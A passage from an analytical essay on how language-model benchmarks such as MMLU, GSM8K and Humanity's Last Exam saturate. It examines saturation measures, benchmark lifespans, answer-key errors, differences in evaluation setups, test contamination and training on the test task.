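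The index is best read as a ranking of benchmarks by how tightly their leaderboards have bunched. It can't show that any particular models are equal, and it doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench therefore gets 0.99, the highest value in the table, although its best model still misses a fifth of the marks, and by the paper's own definitions the benchmark has stagnated.

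Other researchers have begun to use the index anyway. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it with the same settings to seven writing benchmarks. The error formula suits these benchmarks less well because it assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from judges need a different formula. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) argues more generally that comparing leaderboard scores cannot reveal what in the questions caused the saturation. Models may have mastered the subject or found patterns in the answer options that give away the correct one.

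### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept those that dealt only with text, appeared in at least five reports, and had clear scoring and a good leaderboard. They then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps. The final 60 include MMLU and several of its descendants. A team of 23 then recorded the properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and how its makers wrote the questions.

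Twenty-nine of the 60 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had at least 0.9. The paper tests six ideas about which benchmarks saturate sooner:

| Expected to saturate sooner | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
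| Tests with machine-made questions | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones too new to judge |
| Tests with fixed answer options | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Older, more popular tests | All 60 | Weak trend with age; none with popularity once age is taken into account |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 free-form | No clear difference |

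Age explains less than the paper's summary suggests. The paper found that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. If the three age groups are of similar size, each has about 20 benchmarks, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 15 points. The paper reports that the trend is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls it suggestive but not proof of a law of ageing. When Akhtar and colleagues included all the properties in one regression, age was one of the two most consistent factors. But the regression uses about ten properties to explain 88% of the variation among only 60 benchmarks, and such a close fit is a reason for caution.

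Perhaps more surprisingly, nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old were not highly saturated, despite how much models improved in that time. Outdated leaderboards may be the reason. Akhtar and colleagues say that many leaderboards are not updated regularly and leave out new models, and a developer has little reason to run its latest model on a test from 2018. The top five models on such a leaderboard may come from different years, with wide gaps between their scores.

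The other consistent factor was size, as longer tests were less saturated. This is built into the index. For the same scores, a test with 16 times as many questions has half the standard error and so twice the R, which lowers an index of 0.7 to 0.24. Longer tests do separate models better, so the advice to write more questions is sound, but it follows from basic statistics and doesn't depend on the benchmark data.

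The researchers have given the most attention to their claim about secrecy. They say in the abstract that hiding test data "shows no protective effect", and private test sets come first in a list of myths in the slides by Akhtar and Reuel. Yet only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four were saturated, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated and secrecy makes no difference, all four would still be unsaturated by chance about one time in sixteen. The researchers compared the index values themselves, which is somewhat more sensitive than counting, but four benchmarks are still far too few to rule out a large benefit.

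A better argument for their conclusion doesn't depend on the four benchmarks. Scores can rise because models have seen the questions or because models have become more able, and secrecy prevents only the first. Most of the rise on MMLU seems to have come from larger models and better training, so a secret MMLU would probably have saturated only a little later. A secret benchmark may last no longer than a public one, but when it saturates, we have more reason to believe that models can do what it tests.

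Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation neutral in itself, since it should happen when models master a task. But bunched scores look the same whether or not the models have mastered it. Kiela and colleagues report that models scoring over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no higher than 50% on newer questions of the same kind, where guessing gives about 33%. People wrote the newer questions to fool such models, which exaggerates the drop, but the models had clearly not mastered the task.

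### How long benchmarks have lasted

In 2021 Kiela and colleagues wrote that models had once taken decades to overtake people on a benchmark but now routinely took only a few years. The following year Ott and colleagues published a much larger survey, covering 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and covered 2008 to mid-2021.

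Many benchmarks never reached saturation because people hardly used them. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. Scores on the more widely used ones often levelled off quickly, and the researchers say that this had become more marked in the years just before the survey. They don't give a typical lifespan in months, and their method would have missed the shortest ones, because they sorted score histories by shape only if these had at least five record results spread over at least a year. They also estimate that the website held only about a third of published records.

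More recent estimates are shorter but have less evidence behind them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) say in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast with two of the group's benchmark developers, the host says most saturate within months and the very good ones in a year or two. These are the impressions of people who know the field well, and nobody seems to have repeated Ott and colleagues' survey with later data. The study of 60 benchmarks partly supports them, since scores had already bunched at the top on over 40% of the tests under two years old.

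Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, as a success. He dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years later. GPQA lasted no longer than MMLU, even though its makers paid experts to write the questions and test each other's. In MirrorCode, models have to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Its lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, set out to make it very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before he released it. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that is saturated on release is worth having because it settles what models can do, but such a benchmark is informative only briefly.

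### A formula for the life of a test

Ho and colleagues also give a simple model of how scores rise, and from it we can work out why some tests last longer than others. They assume that each AI model has a single level of ability, C, and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, D. The score then follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, a, controls how steeply scores rise around that point and reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Ability has no natural unit, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of pronoun puzzles, a slope of 1. They fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

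The rest is an illustration and is not in their paper. Say that a test is useful while the best models score between 10% and 90%. A score of 90% means that a(C − D) equals ln 9, or about 2.20, and a score of 10% means that it equals −2.20. The test therefore covers a range of 4.39/a units of ability. If the best models gain r units a year, the test lasts for

4.39/(a × r) years

With a slope of 1 and a gain of 0.55 units a year, a benchmark takes eight years to saturate, or between 6.6 and 9.8 years at the ends of the confidence interval. With a slope of 4, it takes two years. If Ho and colleagues are right that recent benchmarks last one to two years, and if those benchmarks start near 10%, their slopes must be between 4 and 8.

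The formula also makes clear that a test's life depends on the speed of progress as much as on its design. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of speed in their data and found one in April 2024, from about 0.35 units a year to 0.69. That would have cut the life of every test roughly in half. (Their method often reports changes that aren't there. In simulations with steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.)

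For MMLU, two scores are enough to estimate the time to saturation. On a logistic curve the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by a × r each year, so we don't need to know the slope and the speed separately. Corrected for guessing, UnifiedQA's 48.9% in September 2020 becomes 31.9%, and GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023 becomes 81.9%. The log-odds rose from −0.76 to 1.51, or about 0.91 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes nearly five years. But UnifiedQA was already at 31.9% when the test came out, which left just over three years to reach 90%.

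By this calculation, MMLU should have been saturated in December 2023, with a corrected score of 90%, or 92.5% before correction. The highest uncorrected score that month was 90.0%, and even o1 reached only 92.3% nine months later. Progress near the top was slower than the curve predicts, probably in part because of mistakes in the answer key. Developers' fading interest may also have contributed.

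### Whether breadth helps a test last

Each question on a test has its own difficulty, and the test's curve is the average of the curves for its questions. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model how benchmarks age and assume that a question separates AI models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best ones. Once the best models are well past that difficulty, every model gets the question right, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. A question far beyond the best models doesn't help either, because every model gets it wrong.

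If every question has a slope of 4 and all are equally difficult, the whole test also has a slope of 4. At 0.55 units a year, the best models then take two years to go from 10% to 90%. If the questions have the same slope but their difficulties are spread evenly over three units of ability, the models take 4.7 years, because they master the easy questions well before the hard ones.

Adding subjects does not by itself make a test last longer. If 57 subjects have questions of the same difficulty, and one general ability raises the score in all of them, then every subject has the same curve and so does their average. The test lasts two years, as it would with a single subject. Adding subjects helps only if some take longer to saturate than others, either because their questions are harder for models or because they need abilities that improve later or more slowly.

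MMLU's makers were relying on something like this when they argued that a model would have to fix many separate weaknesses. They were partly right, since the test did mix levels of difficulty and mathematics lagged behind for years. But Chinchilla and o1 each improved on an earlier model in the great majority of subjects, which is what we would expect if a general ability accounted for most of the improvement. To the extent that it did, adding a 58th subject at the same level would not have delayed saturation.

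Ott and colleagues nevertheless suggest extending a benchmark's life by combining many smaller tests of different kinds, and they mention BIG-Bench, which has over 200. They didn't test whether this works. They found that 20 popular datasets contained more sub-tests than 20 unpopular ones, which is evidence about what researchers like to use. Akhtar and colleagues also give BIG-Bench as an example of a design that resists saturation, though they had left it out of the 60 benchmarks they studied because it lacked good enough results.

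For a fixed number of questions, a wider spread of difficulty makes a test last longer but makes it less informative about current models. Halving the slope doubles the life of the test, but it also halves the difference in score between any two models of given ability, because most of the questions are too easy or too hard to separate them. The test then needs about four times as many questions to tell the models apart as reliably as before.

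MMLU's breadth made its scores more precise, even late in its use, but did much less to slow their rise. Its 57 subjects supplied enough questions that a lead of about two-thirds of a point is statistically significant even when the best model scores 92%, counting only the chance error from which questions were chosen. A one-subject test with 100 questions would need a lead of about nine points.

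## How do wrong answer keys and scoring choices limit a score?

A longer test reduces the effect of luck on a score, but not the effect of mistakes in the answer key or the marking. On MMLU, the best models probably lose more marks to these mistakes than to gaps in their knowledge.

### The audit of MMLU

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. Fourteen experts checked, in a fixed order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether MMLU's key gave that option. They also compared questions with their original sources where they could find them. The rechecked set is called MMLU-Redux.

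"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, or about 900 of the 14,079 test questions. The error rate varies widely by subject. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had an error, and the key gave the wrong letter for about a third of the questions. The keyed answer to one Virology question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry had errors in more than 20% of questions.

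Many of the errors look clerical. In College Chemistry, some multi-line questions had lost their last option, and part of the question had become option A. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. A Formal Logic key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong. Other faults are matters of judgement, such as law questions that don't specify American law. The experts sometimes disagreed about whether a question had an error. When three of them independently checked five of the worst subjects, their agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 1.0 in Formal Logic but only 0.67 in Virology.

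Gema and colleagues also report that model rankings change when only questions without errors are counted, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their main example is Llama 3.1 405B, which rises from 16th to first in Virology. The 16th place comes from a leaderboard of more than 50 models, and the first place comes from a comparison of ten, among which Llama had been eighth. Only 43 of the Virology questions had no errors. Based on the reported percentages, all ten models appear to have answered between 37 and 40 of these correctly, with four tied for first, so the new ranking rests on a difference of at most three questions.

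Errors in the answer key can't explain the changes in another subject, Human Sexuality. GPT-4's score falls from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. It missed about one question in eleven overall, so removing a few bad questions couldn't leave it wrong on most of the rest. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% and 40% to 94% and 95%. The most likely explanation is a difference in how the researchers ran or marked the models.

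### The arithmetic of a ceiling

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's true accuracy, and m how often the model happens to give the same answer as a wrong key. Then

observed score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A model that knows everything has a = 1. If it never agrees with a wrong key, m is 0 and it scores 1 − e, which for MMLU is 93.5%. Here is the formula with e = 0.0649:

| True accuracy (%) | Score if m = 0 | Score if m = 25% | Score if m = 50% |
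|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| 99 | 92.6 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 |

If m is the same for both models, the two-point gap between 97% and 99% hardly shrinks. But if the weaker model agrees with wrong keys 29 percentage points more often than the stronger one, it catches up. A model could do this by having memorised the test, wrong letters included, or by having learned the same misconception as whoever wrote the key. Scores above the ceiling are therefore a reason to suspect one or the other. (In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, which Gema and colleagues consider possible evidence of memorisation.)

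The ceiling of 93.5% is too low, however, because the 6.49% counts questions with any kind of error, and a perfect model would still get some of them right. If two options are correct, it would pick the one in the key about half the time, and it could often guess what an unclear question was meant to ask. So a score of 95% on MMLU doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

This makes high scores hard to interpret. If m is 0, o1's 92.3% corresponds to a true accuracy of nearly 99%, but if m is 50%, it corresponds to about 95%. That range is wider than the gap between o1 and Gemini Ultra.

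Wrong answer keys and scoring choices mattered little in 2020. GPT-3 lost 56 points out of 100, and bad questions can account for at most six or seven of them. But a model with a true accuracy of 99% that never agrees with a wrong key would lose 7.4 points, 6.5 of them because of bad questions.

### What a saturated score can hide

It's tempting to conclude that the last few errors on an old benchmark are all the benchmark's fault. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took questions from 15 older benchmarks, gave them to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model had got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and threw out badly written questions. The results are what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. (The method misses any bad question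 on which all the models agree with the key.)

Bad questions caused most of the apparent errors on many of the tests, including 91% on HotpotQA, a reading test, and 77% on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, a grade-school maths test where the best models had levelled off at around 95% accuracy, bad questions caused 48% of the apparent errors, and the rest were real mistakes.

Only two of the 270 questions in MMLU's High School Mathematics were bad, and they caused just 5% of the errors. On the other 268, o1 made one mistake, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 21, and Mistral Small made 62. So while MMLU as a whole was close to its ceiling, this part could still separate models easily.

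Some of the failures followed a pattern. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that a school needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". When the researchers wrote more problems like this with prime numbers as answers, the model made the same mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and their successors may not make these mistakes. But developers who had stopped looking at saturated tests had little chance of noticing such mistakes.

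Even careful audits add some errors. Vendrow and colleagues agreed with MMLU-Redux on 99 of the 100 mathematics questions they had in common. On the remaining question, an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of 2024, is harder to recheck than school mathematics. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published research. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

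The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They call the problem expert disagreement rather than error, and estimate it at 15.4% for all the public questions and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% under another method of review. "Disagreement" is the fairer word where specialists differ. But if experts reject 18% of the answers in those subjects, a model that agrees with the experts will score about 82% there, so even the organisers' figure implies a much lower ceiling than MMLU's.

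Later audits found more problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, so not all 1,143 had wrong keys. One wrong key was for a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers had to say how often the second model accepts if the two are identical. The answer in the key was less than always, on the grounds that there are small numerical differences between hardware operations, but in theory the second model always accepts.

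After the revisions, seven models gained between 8 and 12 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33.4% to 43.3%. Their order stayed the same, apart from a tie that the new scores broke. The errors had made every model look worse without changing which looked best. (Some of the gain may be too generous. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair bad questions, which could have pulled the new key towards what models tend to say.)

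OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions on every attempt. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a team based mainly at Yale had specialists review those 98. The specialists blamed the question or the answer key in 86 cases, the grader in four, and the model in eight.

When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores almost nothing is enough to produce the whole rise, so the rise doesn't show that the model had answered them correctly. The audit does show that the test had little room for improvement, because about 43 of the 53 points that seemed to remain were on questions with no valid answer. A test with this many faulty questions looks like a lasting measure only because nobody can pass it.

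### Why harder tests have more errors

MMLU's questions mostly came from published exams and textbooks, whose answers many people had already used. A question at the edge of research may have an answer that only its author has worked out. Phan and colleagues explain that reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and few such questions can be checked that quickly. The organisers also offered rewards for reporting errors, but an error will be reported only if a specialist who can recognise it comes across the question.

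Specialists also leave out things that seem obvious to them. A question in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, asks for an energy to three decimal places but doesn't say which of two standard conventions to use. One convention gives an energy four times as large as the other.

Adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that current models get wrong, raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Humanity's Last Exam used it to make sure its questions were hard. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts submit 1,000 questions, that 50 of them have a wrong key, and that models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The filter removes 760 of those 950 and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong and the question stays in. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of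 240).

If the models answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 sound questions remain after filtering, and the bad questions outnumber them. Filtering out the questions that better models can answer therefore requires more checking, while the questions also become harder to check.

### How prompts and marking move a score

Even with a perfect key, someone must decide how to ask the question and what counts as an answer. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang measured how much these choices mattered for MMLU. They used HELM, Stanford's system for running many models through the same tests, to give 25 models the same five worked examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompt. Each model had to write out a letter as its answer. MMLU's makers had instead compared the probabilities a model gave to the four letters, but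 by 2024 some companies no longer let outsiders see those probabilities.

Most results were close to the developers' reported scores, but some differed by up to five points. GPT-4 scored 82.4% rather than the reported 86.4%, and Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% rather than 78.5%. Chance can't explain gaps this large, since it typically moves a score on the full test by only about a third of a point.

All eight models whose developers kept the weights private scored lower in Mai and Liang's tests than reported, by about three points on average, while 13 of the 17 open models scored slightly higher. Developers may have picked prompts that suited their own models. The standard prompt may also have been unfair to chat models. Claude 3, for example, answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give a single letter. Neither set of scores is definitive. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, Google reported 71.8%,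 Mai and Liang found 70.0%, and another outside team had found 65.2%.

Marking is harder when models write their own answers instead of choosing a letter. PHYBench, a physics test, uses software to compare the model's formula with the one in the answer key. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the software gave no credit. Of the 56 PHYBench failures that the Yale team's specialists examined, 40 were correct answers that the software had rejected.

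Using a language model as the grader helps, and graders are still improving. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, reported in August that more robust grading had slightly raised scores on its overall index but left the rankings largely the same.

The choice of evaluation made a much bigger difference on CritPt. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues ran 56 of these with the wording unchanged, and the model scored 82.6%. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the published figure. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. But they had no access to the official answers and used their own specialists' solutions, so some of the gap could also come from physicists disagreeing about the answers.

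## Do rising scores show more ability or better preparation for the test?

Preparation for a test can make models look more capable than they are, so some of the rise on MMLU from 43.9% to above 90% may not reflect greater ability. Errors in an answer key mostly have the opposite effect.

Three things can raise scores on a benchmark, and all three can affect the same model. Models may have become more able in general. Their training data may have contained test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Or developers may have trained their models on the test task, meaning material that resembles the test in subject or format but doesn't include its questions.

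Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind, which no model can have memorised. This check doesn't detect training on the test task, because a model that has practised on many thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on new ones too. To measure the effect of practice, researchers have to change the format of the test or give every model the same practice.

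| Cause of a higher score | New questions, same format | Same questions, different format |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Contamination | Gain disappears | Gain may remain if the model remembers the wording of the answer |
| Training on the test task | Gain remains | Gain shrinks or disappears |

### How much a leak can add

Suppose that a share c of a test's questions has leaked into a model's training data, and that the model always gets these right. It answers the rest with its true accuracy, a. Then

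score = (1 − c) × a + c

A model with a true accuracy of 80% that has memorised 10% of the questions scores 0.9 × 80% + 10%, or 82%. In general, memorising a share c of the questions adds c × (1 − a) to the score of a model with true accuracy a, so it raises weak models' scores most. Memorising 10% of the questions adds 5.6 points for a model with GPT-3's score on MMLU, but only one point for a model that would otherwise have scored 90%.

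A model with GPT-3's ability would have had to memorise 76% of MMLU to reach GPT-4's 86.4%, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores. But even a small leak can change which model is ahead. A model that scores 82% with the help of a leak would rank above one that scores 81% without any, even if the second is more accurate on questions that were in neither model's training data.

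### Signs of memorisation in MMLU

In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues looked for memorisation in GPT-3 and found that the model tended to do worse, not better, in subjects where the wording of the questions was more predictable to it. They compared averages for whole subjects, so they would have missed a few memorised questions in each. Wording can also be predictable without having been memorised. The questions in Moral Scenarios, for example, share a template, and GPT-3 did badly on them. Hendrycks and colleagues promised to publish a list of their sources to make it less likely that future models would be trained on the exact questions. Such a list only helps if developers remove those pages from their training data, and it doesn't cover copies elsewhere on the web.

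Zhao, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried a more direct test in *MMLU-CF*. They gave 40 models questions from MMLU without the answer options and checked whether the models wrote out the missing options. About four models matched the original options between 1% and 5% of the time, and the others did so less than 1% of the time. On new questions the team had collected, every model matched the options less than 0.2% of the time.

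By the formula above, a leak of 5% adds one point to the score of a model with 80% accuracy. The true leak could be larger, because a model may remember the right answer without being able to list the wrong ones. But some of the matches could have occurred without a leak. One of the paper's examples asks which disease doctors treat with recombinant alpha-iduronidase, and the options, in alphabetical order, are Fabry disease, Gaucher disease, Hurler syndrome and Pompe disease. All four are inherited disorders that doctors treat by replacing a missing enzyme. A model that knew some medicine might list them without having seen the question.

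Zhao and colleagues also changed the wording, which should hurt a model that has memorised it. They had GPT-4o rephrase the questions and then shuffled the options. Finally, in about half of the questions, they replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They did this both to MMLU and to their new questions:

| Questions | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
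| MMLU, original | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, rephrased and shuffled | 85.0 | 67.3 | 65.2 |
| MMLU, options also replaced | 79.8 | 62.1 | 59.1 |
| New questions, original | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| New questions, rephrased and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| New questions, options also replaced | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

Rephrasing and shuffling lowered the MMLU scores by three to four points, which the paper attributes to contamination. But it also lowered scores on the new questions, by about two points. Rephrasing can make a question less clear, so scores might fall somewhat even if no model had memorised anything. The difference between the two drops is a better estimate of what memorisation added on MMLU, and it is between 0.9 and 1.6 points. (The new questions also came from public websites, so models may have seen some of them too. In that case the estimate is too low.)

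The finished benchmark, MMLU-CF, has 10,000 private test questions and 10,000 public ones. All 50 models in the paper's main comparison scored 3.2 to 18.6 points lower on it than on MMLU. OpenAI's o1 fell from 92.3% to 80.3%, and GPT-4o from 88.0% to 73.4%.

Contamination probably accounts for little of these large drops. GPT-4o scored 8.2 points lower on the new questions before any rewriting, and Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen harder questions. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of nearly a third of MMLU's questions below level 4 on a scale from 0 to 9, while its ratings of the new set centred on level 6. Rephrasing and shuffling lowered the score by another 1.9 points, and replacing options, which makes questions harder, lowered it by the remaining 4.5.

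### A twin of a school mathematics test

To measure contamination cleanly, a new test has to be as hard as the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a test designed to match the difficulty of the grade-school maths test GSM8K. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and spent about $180,000 on GSM1k.

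GSM1k has 1,205 word problems, all written without help from language models. Each writer saw three problems from GSM8K and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw the problem out if the two answers differed. This removed about a third of the 2,108 original problems. The team later discarded some of the others so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

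The two tests were hard to tell apart. When 19 people saw four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in fifteen minutes. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also scored about the same on both tests. This is a weak check, though, because one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of the problems on either test.

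| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Of the 63 models in the paper's main results, 17 had a statistically significant drop in score and two had a statistically significant rise. Scores for Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped at almost every size. Scores for the frontier models of the time hardly dropped.

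If leaked questions were the only cause, rearranging the formula would give the share of questions a model had memorised, c = (score − a)/(1 − a). For Phi-2 this is 0.062/0.496, or about one question in eight. But Phi-2 also solved about half of the new problems, so it hadn't only memorised answers.

The comparison provides very little evidence about whether test questions leaked into GPT-4o's training data. If 10% of the questions leaked, a model with 93% accuracy would gain only 0.7 points, which is less than the chance error of about one point. GPT-4o may well have seen part of GSM8K, but its high score didn't depend on that. Hugh Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and that Mistral is unlikely to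 have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

This is less reassuring for a knowledge test. School maths problems share a small number of methods, so a model that learns those methods from leaked problems can use them on new ones. Memorising the answer to one virology question helps much less with answering another.

Leakage doesn't fully explain the drops either. Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, as a sign of whether it had seen them. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points even though it assigned the text a comparatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that rewarded correct steps, and these rewards may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.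 The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to keep.

Developers can't easily block all of these routes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, cites earlier research reporting that paraphrased questions can get past filters that look for matching text. A benchmark's content can also leak through datasets based on it and through repeated testing on the same questions, according to the same review. Some developers now search more widely. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, for identical passages,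 near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But checking new training tasks can't reveal what a model learned in earlier stages of training.

### The effect of practice

Even a perfect filter for copied questions would miss training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't consider such training cheating. They note that developers began to describe these practices openly in late 2023. Some added instructions and example answers to pretraining, and others chose their mix of training text based on how it affected benchmark scores.

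To measure the effect, they tested 56 open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing. Scores stay at r until log C passes c₀, then rise at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

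The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it again. The practice was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models gained much more from this than newer ones, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

GSM1k could not have detected this effect, because practice on school maths problems helps as much with new problems as with old ones. The 19-point average lead on GSM8K was more than twice the biggest drop on GSM1k.

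Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have good evidence that practice did not simply hide a real difference between the models. When they gave practice to only some of the older models, those models gained a lead of about the same size, which disappeared once the rest had practised too.

They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These normally don't show a model the options, and its answer is whichever option it finds the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but when the questions had lettered options, as on MMLU, they led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When MMLU's own questions no longer showed the options, the newer models lost their lead. They would probably have kept it if they had memorised the answers or known more. So most of their advantage seems to have come from being better at multiple-choice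 questions, which is a real skill but not the one MMLU's makers wanted to measure.

Training on the test task affected MMLU scores from the start. UnifiedQA, which held the first record, had been trained on other question sets. Even its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%, while the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 26.0%. The scores of the smaller GPT-3 versions may therefore have understated their knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models started to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² operations of training compute. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰. The sudden rise in scores between the two largest versions of GPT-3 was probably due in part to a better ability to handle the test format.

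Better preparation still explains only a small part of the rise on MMLU. If GPT-4 had the full benefit of such practice, about 7 points, and GPT-3 had none, about 35 of the 42.5 points between them would remain. This estimate is rough because the 7-point figure comes from open models and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

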